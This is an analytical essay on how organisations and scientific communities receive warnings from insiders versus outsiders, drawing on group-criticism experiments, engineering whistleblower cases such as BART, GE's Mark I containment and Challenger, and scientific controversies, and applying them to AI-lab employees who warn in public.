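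Hornsey, Robson and colleagues (2008) tried three ways of softening an outsider's criticism of a nation. Saying that the criticism applied to only part of the group made no difference. Praising the group first made people less defensive, but it helped insider critics as much as outsiders. Admitting that the critic's own country had similar problems also made people less defensive and looked the most promising for outsiders.

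Ireland, Turner and colleagues, in *They Have a Point*, tried praise and balanced criticism, in which critics also find fault with their own group, with their 827 American participants. They got nearly the reverse result. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the negativity of the remarks as follows:

| Critic | Negativity |
| --- | --- |
| Member of the group | 2.97 |
| Outsider | 3.88 |
| Outsider who also criticised their own group | 3.84 |
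| Outsider who praised the group first | 2.67 |

Balanced criticism did not help the outsider, but praise put the outsider slightly ahead of an ordinary member. Ireland and colleagues suggest that, given the history of race relations in the United States, listeners may assume that a speaker who only criticizes is prejudiced, and that hearing the speaker criticize their own race too does not change listeners' minds.

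They write in their abstract that praise did not reduce the effect among African Americans, but the averages are more encouraging. On a combined measure of how fair, constructive and convincing the remarks seemed, African American participants gave an average rating of 2.40 to an outsider who only criticized, 3.24 to an outsider who also offered praise, and 3.88 to a member. Praise closed more than half of the gap between outsider and member, but only about 40 people heard each kind of outsider, so the exact fraction is unreliable. None of the techniques changed how willing participants were to act on the criticism.

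An outsider can also say that the criticism is meant to help. In the 2024 paper, Rösler and colleagues had people divide 20 hypothetical euros between themselves and a charity, then showed them one-word verdicts such as "uncooperative" when they kept too much. Some of the people delivering the verdicts said they wanted to help the participant improve, while others said they wanted to show their own moral superiority. The researchers concluded that communicating good intentions was beneficial. This is modest evidence for campaigners, because the first study had 44 participants and the "outsiders" were people with a different approach to sharing money, not people the participants were in conflict with. A company that suspects a protester of wanting to shut it down may not believe the protester's stated good intentions.

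Several other approaches have some support:

- Saying "we" instead of "they", to appeal to a larger group that includes both sides. Tan reports that this reduced defensiveness in Hornsey, Trembath and Gunthorpe's research. A professor could address a lab's staff as fellow AI researchers.
- Criticising competence instead of morality. In a second study by Rösler and colleagues, with 385 people, motivation to improve averaged 3.15 out of 7 after criticism of competence and 2.60 after criticism of morality, whichever group the critic came from.
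- Finding a member who will publicly accept the criticism. Rösler and colleagues cite research by McCrea and Thürmer in which this helped a vaccine expert.
- Giving listeners another way to feel good about their group. In the last two of their five experiments, Thürmer and colleagues had some students first write about their group's virtues in an unrelated area, and those students no longer neglected their work to argue with an outsider.
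- Reminding listeners that dissent and free speech are valuable, which made criticism more persuasive in Adelman and Dasgupta's final experiment even though the group was under threat.

A lab's managers can use the last two more easily than a critic can. A protester cannot easily get staff to reflect on the company's virtues before they read a leaflet, but a manager could open a meeting about an outside report by saying that the company wants to hear objections.

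### What to expect when a lab employee warns in public

Consider an employee who publishes a signed warning that their own lab's safety plan will not work.

If the experiments carry over to AI labs, colleagues should receive an employee's public warning worse than the same warning in an internal memo, because the employee went to outsiders. The public should receive it better than the same warning from a campaigner, because people without a stake in the lab also seem to prefer internal critics. So a public warning could raise the employee's standing outside the company while lowering it inside. The evidence for the prediction about colleagues is stronger, since the experiments on bystanders mostly used nations, not companies.

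An employee who has worked at the lab for years and plainly wants it to succeed should get a better hearing than a new hire. Remarks like Evan Hubinger's that Anthropic was "trying its best" should help with colleagues, whatever their effect on readers who distrust the company.

Timing should matter as well. If regulators are investigating the lab or a rival has just overtaken it, colleagues are more likely to ask what the employee stands to gain. This is unfortunate, because a lab under pressure may be more likely to cut corners and so need the warning more.

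Colleagues may also be more sympathetic than they appear. They are likely to criticize the employee more in a company-wide chat channel, where senior managers can see them, than in an anonymous survey. A manager who wants to know whether staff share the employee's concern would learn more from the survey.

An employee would probably do better to criticise the company's competence, for example by saying "our tests would not catch this behaviour", than to accuse it of gambling with people's lives. In Rabinovich and Morton's research, attacking a group's character sometimes worked for outside critics, but not for members.

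Working in the industry should help an employee much less when they criticise a lab other than their own, since even bystanders may apply the rule against criticising other people's groups. Criticism of "what we are all doing" should be better received.

Reactions are hardest to predict when an employee resigns before giving a warning. Leaving could look like the weak attachment that eliminated members' advantage in Hornsey, Trembath and Gunthorpe's experiments. But colleagues who know what the employee gave up might take the resignation as proof of how much the employee cared.

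## What happened to engineers who warned from inside?

In four well-known cases, engineers with inside knowledge of a project warned that it was unsafe or would not work. The cases involve a commuter railway, a nuclear reactor maker, the space shuttle and a missile-defence programme. People in authority listened to all of them at some point, but none got what they asked for at the time.

### The San Francisco railway, 1972

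Stephen Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* describes how three engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a commuter railway serving the San Francisco area, came to doubt that its automatic train control system would work. The system was to run trains at up to 80 miles an hour. The consortium of three engineering firms directing BART's construction gave Westinghouse a $26 million contract for it.

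Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had spent ten months working with the Westinghouse group. He thought neither BART nor the consortium was set up to oversee the work properly, and predicted that once the whole system was running, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, had similar doubts. Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, thought BART and the consortium were supervising equipment installation and testing unprofessionally.

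The three BART engineers told their managers first. Hjortsvang wrote five memos, beginning in April 1969, and got no significant response. Blankenzee got vague answers and warnings not to become a "troublemaker". In late 1971 the three bypassed their managers and went to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. Helix went to the press. According to Gordon Friedlander, who covered BART for an engineering magazine, Hjortsvang thought going public was the worst thing Helix could do for their proposals.

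The board heard the criticisms at a public meeting in February 1972 and backed BART's management, by ten votes to two in most accounts. Managers then worked out who had talked to Helix. They told the three engineers to resign or be fired, and dismissed them in early March when they refused. BART gave no written reasons, but Hjortsvang said its general manager had accused the engineers of disloyalty. OpenAI, by contrast, publicly accused three safety researchers of a breach of trust when it fired them in 2026.

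Just before the board meeting, Bruder had phoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers. Members of its local chapter looked into the engineers' claims, agreed with the main points and helped produce a report for the state senate. That report led the legislature to start its own investigation, which found several instances of mismanagement. A panel of distinguished engineers later found that the train control was poorly engineered.

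On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a train sped up when it should have slowed down and overran the station at Fremont, injuring several people. The engineers had criticised how BART was developing and testing the system but had not predicted this particular fault, so Unger goes too far when he writes in his encyclopedia article, *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, that the crash "decisively confirmed" their concerns. Unger blames a short circuit in a transistor, while Friedlander, in *Bigger bugs in Bart?*, blames a crystal oscillator. The investigations are better evidence that the engineers were right, because they examined the same problems the engineers had raised.

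The professional society gave the engineers uneven support. Some of its officers, including the president whom Bruder had phoned, charged the local chapter with unethical conduct under a rule against criticising other engineers. The experiments on group criticism found that listeners preferred to hear it from members, but this rule discouraged members from giving it. The society's board rejected the charges and commended the chapter, but the society soon dropped the matter, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the consortium's firms.

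The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a larger professional body, did more. The three engineers had sued BART for $885,000, and in January 1975 the IEEE filed an amicus curiae brief, which is advice to a court from someone who isn't a party to the case. The IEEE took no position on the facts, but asked the court to rule that an engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten duty to protect public safety, so that an employer who fires an engineer for fulfilling that duty breaks the contract.

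The court never decided the question, because the engineers soon settled for a reported $75,000, less than a tenth of their claim. They were short of money, and they had weakened their case by falsely telling managers that they were not behind Helix's intervention. The three took between one and two years to re-establish their careers. The legislature's report, which their warning had prompted, did not mention them. Lawyers have used the brief's argument in later cases, and in 1978 the IEEE created a procedure for helping members whose careers were at risk because they had followed its ethics code.

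### General Electric, 1976

Dale Bridenbaugh, an engineer at General Electric (GE), led an industry group that reviewed the company's Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material during a nuclear reactor accident. Many plants use a large, strong dome for this. GE's cheaper design directs steam from a broken pipe into a pool of water, which condenses the steam and keeps the pressure down.

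In 1975 the group found that if a reactor of this design lost its coolant, steam and air would rush into the pool with a force the designers had not accounted for. Bridenbaugh said in ABC News' *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011) that this "could tear the containment apart". In an interview published by Today, he said that he had wanted some plants to shut down until engineers finished analysing the problem, but that GE and the electricity companies had refused.

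He resigned in February 1976 with two colleagues, Gregory Minor and Richard Hubbard. They announced their resignations to the press and went to work for a California referendum campaign to restrict new reactors.

GE responded that the three had never raised "any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power" with management, Time reported that month in *The San Jose Three*. The magazine said that no one doubted their sincerity, but that they had presented no new arguments. It also reported that all three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a group that taught reverence for life, and that some scientists suspected a political motive for the timing.

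GE and the engineers may both have been telling the truth, because the public warning was much broader than the technical one, and an engineer could spend years raising the technical concern without mentioning the broader one. At work, Bridenbaugh was concerned that a particular structure might be too weak, while Minor's resignation letter called nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet".

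Congress promptly heard the engineers. Senator John Pastore invited them to testify, along with an engineer who had just resigned from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Ralph Nader, in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, called Pastore the Senate's leading booster of atomic power. The hearing record, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), runs to 1,797 pages. That June, Californians rejected the referendum by about two to one, although the state legislature had passed milder restrictions shortly before the vote.

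The narrower warning had more effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that Mark I containments would survive the accident they were designed for, but without the full safety margin. It exempted the plants from the usual margin requirement, which let them keep running while a longer programme strengthened the containments and restored the margin.

The resignations may have had little to do with that. A 1975 report for GE already said that the company's containments were "likely to be redesigned and retrofitted", according to the Center for Public Integrity. The Center also found that Stephen Hanauer, a senior member of the Atomic Energy Commission's staff, had suggested banning this type of containment in 1972. Joseph Hendrie, a deputy director there, called the idea "attractive" in some ways, but wrote that a ban would create "more turmoil than I can stand".

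Hanauer was an insider with an excellent reputation, and he took his concern to the right person, Hendrie, who saw the sense in it. Hendrie still turned it down because regulators had already been licensing plants with this design, and he was unusually frank about that reason in his memo.

### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in segments. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. When a booster ignited, the pressure inside widened the gap at the joint, and the first ring had to move into place within a fraction of a second to keep hot gas from escaping. The second ring was supposed to be a backup.

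Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that a cold ring was like "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". His tests had shown that the backup ring could stay in contact with the metal for about the first 170 milliseconds. He feared that a cold first ring would take longer than that to seal, and that the backup might no longer work by then.

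Boisjoly had written to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, on 31 July 1985 about the joints, according to the Online Ethics Center. On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger was due to launch, forecasters expected a launch temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers held an urgent meeting, and their colleague Allan McDonald, at the Kennedy Space Center, got NASA to arrange a teleconference for that evening.

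The engineers' main evidence came from the 53°F launch a year earlier. Hot gas had got past the first ring in two joints, and Boisjoly described the grease between the rings as "black just like coal". But someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the damage on the colder flight had been much worse, which he knew from inspecting the parts himself. He could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

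The flight records supported a stronger argument, but comparing only the flights with O-ring damage had hidden it. When the commission later counted all the flights, it found heat damage to the O-rings on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

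Lund began by recommending against a launch below 53°F, and all of Thiokol's engineers appeared to agree. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, did not accept the reasoning. George Hardy, another NASA official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty minutes.

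In that half hour, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again, with a sketch and photographs of the blackened joints, and stopped when they saw they were not getting through. According to Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, someone also pointed out that O-rings had still sealed in tests after engineers deliberately cut pieces out of them. By Boisjoly's account, Mason then asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and one of them rejoined the call and read out reasons for launching.

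Lund told the commission that NASA normally made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he didn't notice the change until days later. Thiokol could not have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that only one of the six joints failed, so a proof that the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them.

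Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, decided not to tell more senior NASA officials about the disagreement. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts, though that is easier to say after an accident. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

McDonald told the commission about the teleconference. Thiokol demoted him but reversed the demotion after members of Congress objected, and he later led the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly was isolated at work and left the company. NASA did not fly another shuttle until September 1988.

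### How the damage came to seem normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slow process behind the launch decision, which she called the normalisation of deviance. A group gets a result that its design did not allow for, studies it and decides that the risk is acceptable. The group then comes to expect that result, so the next, slightly worse one looks like a small step. Vaughan, who spent years studying the decision, rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

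The O-rings fit this description. The design did not allow for hot gas to reach them, but shuttles kept coming back safely with damaged rings, and NASA and Thiokol developed technical reasons to accept the damage. In 1985 NASA formally constrained launches because of the problem, and Mulloy then waived the constraint for six consecutive flights. The engineers took part in this too. One of Boisjoly's charts at the teleconference included what he called his "comfort basis of continuing to fly" in ordinary conditions. So he had to explain why damage he had accepted at 75°F should stop a launch at 26°F.

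Boisjoly knew far more about the joints than an outsider could have, but he had also helped establish what counted as normal. An outsider might have asked why NASA was flying with damaged seals at all. The psychology experiments don't capture this disadvantage of being an insider.

NASA repeated much of this in 2003. During the launch of the shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers worried about the wing and tried three times to get images of it, which the Defense Department might have been able to take while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers wanted to know whether the images were mandatory. The engineers could not show that they were without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed the images to find that out.

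Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email objecting strongly to the refusal but did not send it to the managers. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The investigators, with Vaughan's help, concluded that NASA had again made engineers prove that a situation was unsafe, when it should have required proof of safety.

### Missile defence, 1985

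David Parnas was a leading software engineer who had advised the US Navy for years and did not object to military work in general. In 1985 he joined a government panel on the computing needed for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. He resigned within weeks and explained why in a series of short essays, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

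He argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software. He began with how software differs from most other engineered products. A slightly heavier lorry bends a bridge slightly more, so engineers who test a few loads learn about the loads in between. Software can work perfectly in one case and fail completely in a nearly identical one, and a large program has far too many cases to test them all.

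Programmers usually deal with this by putting software into use and fixing faults as they appear. That would not work for missile defence, because the first realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. The programmers would also have to anticipate missiles and decoys that the enemy was trying to keep secret and could change. Parnas considered several proposed solutions, including artificial intelligence and mathematical proofs that programs are correct, but thought none would be enough. For example, a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification covers what the enemy will do.

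The rest of the panel disagreed. In its report that December, it accepted that the contractors' proposed designs, which were highly centralised, were a bad idea, but said the software was feasible if designers divided the system into loosely connected parts, so that a fault in one would not bring down the others. Other supporters of the programme said that even an imperfect defence would be useful because it would make an attack harder to plan. Parnas answered that he was asking for software people could trust, a lower standard than perfection, and that dividing up the system would not make it trustworthy.

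His critics had a point that a defence that might fail could still be useful, because it could deter an attacker who was unsure whether it would work. But Reagan had promised to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and no government would give up its own missiles for a defence it could not rely on.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a view close to Parnas's in 1988, finding a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. The United States never built the system as Reagan had described it. The cost, the difficulty of the physics and the end of the Cold War would all help to explain that even if Parnas's warning had no effect. Parnas lost little compared with the other engineers, because he was a university professor and the panel was a part-time job.

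### Being heard and being obeyed

All of these engineers got a hearing. BART's board held a public meeting, Congress took testimony from the GE engineers, and NASA officials spent an evening on the phone with Thiokol. Being insiders helped, since an outsider could not have joined the teleconference and would have had trouble getting internal documents to a board member.

Insider status helped the engineers much less with the decision. They were asking someone to accept definite, immediate disruption, such as idle power plants or a delayed launch, to avoid a failure that might never happen. Hendrie's memo and the Challenger teleconference suggest that people can take a danger seriously and still refuse to accept that disruption. More evidence of danger would not necessarily have changed Hendrie's mind, because he objected to the disruption.

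Warnings had more effect when the people in charge could act on them without giving up the project. Regulators had GE's containments strengthened, and BART ran its trains under more traditional controls while engineers worked on the automatic ones. Much of the pressure for change also came from outside bodies, such as a state legislature, a regulator or a presidential commission, that had the power to make the organisation use the information insiders supplied.

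The Challenger engineers came closest to having their advice followed. Hardy had said that he would not launch if Thiokol advised against it, so the engineers only needed to persuade their own managers, and for part of the evening they succeeded. If Thiokol's rules had required the engineers to sign off on the final recommendation, the launch would probably not have happened that morning.

### How often employers retaliate

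Famous cases can't show how common retaliation is. The standard statistical review, by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran in 2005, combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. It examined what makes reporting and retaliation more likely, not how often retaliation happens. Retaliation depended more on the circumstances, such as how much support the person reporting had, than on what that person was like. The review also found that personal and workplace characteristics were more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they actually did. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask employees what they would do in a hypothetical case.

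Surveys have found very different rates of retaliation against employees who report misconduct. In US Merit Systems Protection Board surveys of federal employees in 1992 and 2010, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative surveyed American employees more broadly and found that 44 percent of those who reported misconduct in 2017 experienced retaliation, and 79 percent in 2020.

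Retaliation probably did not nearly double in three years. The answers depend heavily on who takes part and whether they count being shunned as well as being fired, and people may blame retaliation for a setback that had another cause. Most of these reports also concerned misconduct such as fraud or harassment. A manager warned about a risky design has less reason to fear prosecution than one accused of theft, so the rates may not apply to engineers like Boisjoly.

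Fear of retaliation may also matter less than people assume. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes how James Dungan, Liane Young and Adam Waytz analysed survey answers from more than 42,000 US federal employees. They found that moral concerns were a better predictor than fear of reprisal of whether employees reported wrongdoing.

### The warnings that people forget

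Insiders who warn look almost always right in these histories, partly because warnings tend to become famous when a disaster follows. People study the Challenger teleconference because the shuttle was lost. If it had landed safely, Boisjoly would have been one of many engineers who raised an objection and seemed to have worried too much.

Suppose that managers overrule 100 warnings from engineers, and that disasters follow in three cases. Investigators will write reports about those three, and a reader who knows only the reports will conclude that managers should have listened every time. The other 97 warnings will be in old memos, if anyone wrote them down. Warnings that managers acted on are also easy to forget, because if they postponed a launch for a day, there was no accident to investigate.

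The 97 should also not all be counted as false alarms, because a correct warning of a one in twenty chance of disaster will usually be followed by no disaster. Shuttles flew safely five times between Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 and the loss of Challenger, and the joint was dangerous each time.

Hindsight can also make an old warning look more accurate than it was. When three reactors melted down at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, journalists noticed that they were GE Mark I reactors and sought out Bridenbaugh. Time ran the headline *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted*. Bridenbaugh was more careful in an interview that Today published. He said that, as far as he knew, the plant's owners had fixed the flaws he had identified, and that nobody could call the accident "a direct result" of the containment design. He blamed the earthquake and tsunami, along with a containment that was less forgiving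 than some others.

People missed the effect of cold on the O-rings because they looked only at cases where something had gone wrong. Judging insiders' warnings by famous disasters repeats that mistake. To find out how often insiders are right, an organisation would have to record every serious objection when someone raises it, along with that person's estimate of how likely the failure is, and then check what happened in every case.

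## How have scientific communities treated warnings from members and from outsiders?

Scientists who warned about their own field have usually had more success than outsiders who warned about it, but they often also had fame or better evidence. Membership helped much less when they asked colleagues to give up control of their work. The atomic bomb, low-dose radiation and recombinant DNA each drew warnings from several kinds of critic. These factors are hard to separate in those cases, but two recent studies help to do so.

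### The atomic bomb, 1945

By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, were worried about what their own government would do with it. James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired a committee of seven on the question. He had joined the project on condition that he could put his views to someone senior before the United States used the bomb.

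The committee's report of 11 June opposed a surprise attack on Japan. Its members argued that other countries would have their own bombs within a few years, so American safety would depend on an international agreement. They also argued that nobody would trust a country that had used such a weapon without warning. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, so he left it with an aide. There is no good evidence that Stimson ever read it. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work, attached a note pointing out that the committee had not considered the lives a quick end to the war might save. Five days later Compton and three other leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".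 They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Seventy people at Chicago signed the version of 17 July. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, held it until 1 August. Truman was abroad and did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima five days later.

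Groves's delay may not have changed anything, because the insiders disagreed among themselves. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, 15 percent favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Another 46 percent chose a vaguely worded option, a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26 percent wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives watching.

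Szilard had reached a president before, in 1939, when he helped draft a letter warning Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb and got Albert Einstein to sign it. Einstein was not working on nuclear fission, so his signature added fame rather than expertise. Szilard also asked much less of Roosevelt, who only had to start a small research effort, than of Truman, who would have had to hold back a weapon that had cost about two billion dollars.

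After the war the scientists campaigned in public for civilian control of atomic energy, with more success. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who had served on Franck's committee, later chaired the AEC, and by 1969 he had received a warning from an insider himself.

### Low-dose radiation, 1969

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made America's nuclear weapons and both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1969 Ernest Sternglass, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, claimed that fallout from bomb tests had killed about 400,000 American infants. Infant mortality had been falling steadily for decades, but the decline stalled during the years of testing. Sternglass calculated how many more infants would have lived if the decline had continued, and blamed fallout for their deaths.

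This was weak evidence, since many other things could have interrupted the trend. Alice Stewart, the Oxford epidemiologist whose research had inspired Sternglass, said he had got her figures badly wrong. She had found that X-rays before birth doubled a child's small chance of dying from cancer, and he had presented this as a doubling of infant mortality. The physicist Freeman Dyson, however, thought scientists knew so little about the effects of worldwide fallout that "Sternglass may be right".

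The AEC asked John Gofman, an associate director of its Livermore laboratory, to evaluate the claim. Gofman had earned his doctorate under Seaborg, who recruited him in 1963 to run Livermore's research on radiation and health. His colleague Arthur Tamplin did the evaluation and concluded that fallout might have killed up to about 4,000 infants, a hundredth of Sternglass's figure. Calabrese writes in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* that people at Livermore regarded Tamplin as a "hero" for discrediting Sternglass.

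Even so, the AEC did not want to publicize an estimate of 4,000 infant deaths. The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage* says officials told the two men to publish their critique without any estimate. Calabrese says officials wanted the paper in a genetics journal with few readers. Tamplin published it with the estimate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

Gofman and Tamplin then turned to nuclear power. A federal guideline allowed the public an average of 0.17 rem of man-made radiation a year, not counting medical uses. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and natural sources give most people roughly 0.1 rem a year.) The guideline went back to a panel of geneticists in 1956, who had been concerned with inherited defects and made no estimate of cancer. Gofman and Tamplin made one as follows:

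1. A dose of 0.17 rem a year for 30 years comes to about 5 rem.
2. They assumed that each rem raises the cancer rate by 1 percent, so 5 rem would raise it by 5 percent.
3. About 280 in every 100,000 Americans developed cancer each year, and 5 percent of that is 14 more.
4. Among roughly 100 million Americans over 30, this makes 14,000 extra cancers a year.
5. They added 2,000 because young children are more sensitive, and later doubled the total to 32,000 after deciding that radiation was twice as potent as they had assumed.

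The second step matters most. The evidence came from people who had received about 100 rem or more, such as survivors of the atomic bombs. Gofman and Tamplin assumed that the harm shrinks in proportion to the dose and never reaches zero, an assumption known as the linear no-threshold model. Nobody could check this directly, because an increase of a few percent in the cancer rate is very hard to detect.

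Gofman presented the estimate to an engineering conference in October 1969 and got little attention. He presented it again in November to a Senate subcommittee, which had invited him because of his post at Livermore, and this time the national press covered it. Livermore's managers told him to get future talks approved. They then cut much of a talk that Tamplin was due to give in December, but backed down after Gofman told the organisers that the laboratory practised censorship.

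Other scientists also attacked the estimate, including some whom the AEC was not paying. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, called it "highly implausible". Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, thought it was ten times too high even on Gofman's own assumptions. Gofman and Tamplin had written 14 papers in about three weeks to prepare for a congressional hearing in January 1970. One of the papers used Charles Mays's data on bone cancer in dogs. Mays counted 71 numerical mistakes in ten pages and said Gofman and Tamplin had left out results that did not fit.

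The hearing nevertheless led to an official review. Within about a week, Robert Finch, who chaired the council responsible for the guideline, recommended one in a letter that named both men. The National Academy of Sciences published the resulting report, *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation*, in 1972. The review committee did not include Gofman, Tamplin or Sternglass, but it did include Victor Bond, who worked at another AEC laboratory and had published a rebuttal of Gofman.

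In its *Summary and Recommendations*, the committee estimated that exposing everyone to the full guideline dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. The 6,000 estimate is less than a fifth of Gofman and Tamplin's 32,000, although they counted cases rather than deaths, and nearly twice the 3,400 that Bond had offered as an upper limit. The committee called the guideline "unnecessarily high".

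The AEC's defenders were also partly right, because the committee expected man-made sources other than medicine to expose the public to only a few thousandths of a rem a year. Under the committee's linear assumption, 0.003 rem would cause about 100 deaths a year instead of 6,000. The guideline could therefore be lowered at little cost to the industry. In 1971 the AEC had already proposed limiting the dose at a power plant's boundary to about 0.005 rem a year, a hundredth of the previous limit. Gofman and Tamplin had asked for a tenfold cut in the guideline.

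Regulators have used the linear model ever since, and the Environmental Protection Agency extended it to chemicals that cause cancer. Regulators' adoption of the model does not prove Gofman and Tamplin right about the biology. The National Academies' *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) notes that the 1972 estimates implied there was no safe dose, despite a lack of experiments to confirm it. Calabrese, a toxicologist who has long opposed the model, argues that the committee obscured contrary evidence by combining the groups of bomb survivors with the lowest doses. The National Academies reviewed the question in 2006 and still concluded that even the smallest dose could slightly increase the risk.

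Sternglass kept his university post and later led research there on digital X-rays. Gofman and Tamplin both had to leave Livermore. Gofman returned to Berkeley without his generous funding and retired early. Calabrese thinks Gofman's abrasive manner was partly to blame, which is plausible, since he had called the laboratory a "scientific whorehouse". Still, Tamplin went from hero to enemy at Livermore within about a year, during which the target of his criticism changed much more than his methods.

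Being insiders helped Gofman and Tamplin get a hearing in the Senate but did not protect them at work. Sternglass persuaded few specialists that his estimate was right, but without it the AEC would not have asked Livermore for a rebuttal, and Gofman and Tamplin might have taken longer to look at low doses of radiation.

### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1977

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan in 1971 and phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment.

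Pollack had raised the danger in private. At a conference in June 1973, after hearing how easy the technique had become, scientists voted by a large majority to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. A separate vote on making the letter public was much closer. The closer vote fits the experiments in which people thought worse of members who took criticism outside the group.

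The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria, as Berg had planned to do. The signatories admitted that the dangers were only potential, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The warning went against the interests of several signatories, who were giving up experiments they wanted to do and might lose a lead to rivals.

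About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could restart if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Outsiders had some influence even at this meeting. On the last evening, lawyers explained that an accident could lead to ruinous lawsuits, and by several accounts this worried the biologists at least as much as the biological risks did. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines similar to those agreed at Asilomar.

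The organisers had restricted the meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. They barely addressed who would own the technique or profit from it. Yet Stanford had applied for a patent on it three months before the meeting, naming two of the letter's signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, as inventors. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The Soviet Union was meanwhile setting up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that secretly used genetic engineering to develop weapons. Further sessions at Asilomar would probably not have stopped this programme, but they might have led biologists to start watching for it sooner.

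The narrow agenda had a practical justification. The participants had less than four days, knew about laboratory hazards, and might not have agreed on anything if they had also had to settle the future of human genetics. But the agenda also limited discussion to risks they could manage themselves, leaving out those that might have given others a say in whether the research went ahead.

Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, argued in an open letter to the conference that biologists could no more regulate themselves than the tobacco industry could limit cigarettes. Its members wanted the moratorium to continue, and they wanted technicians, cleaners and the public to have a part in the decision. Several of them were insiders to the science, as molecular biologists at Harvard and MIT, but they were outside the small group that had set the agenda. The conference did not adopt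 their proposals.

Eminence did not help critics much either. Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped James Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, warned in 1976 that "you cannot recall a new form of life". He had mocked molecular biologists for years, which made him easy to dismiss. Robert Sinsheimer was harder to dismiss because he headed biology at Caltech and had been an early enthusiast for genetic engineering. He feared that moving genes between bacteria and higher organisms would breach a natural barrier and affect evolution unpredictably, so he wanted to confine the work to a few high-security laboratories. Other biologists replied that bacteria probably pick up such genes in nature, and the NIH did not adopt his plan.

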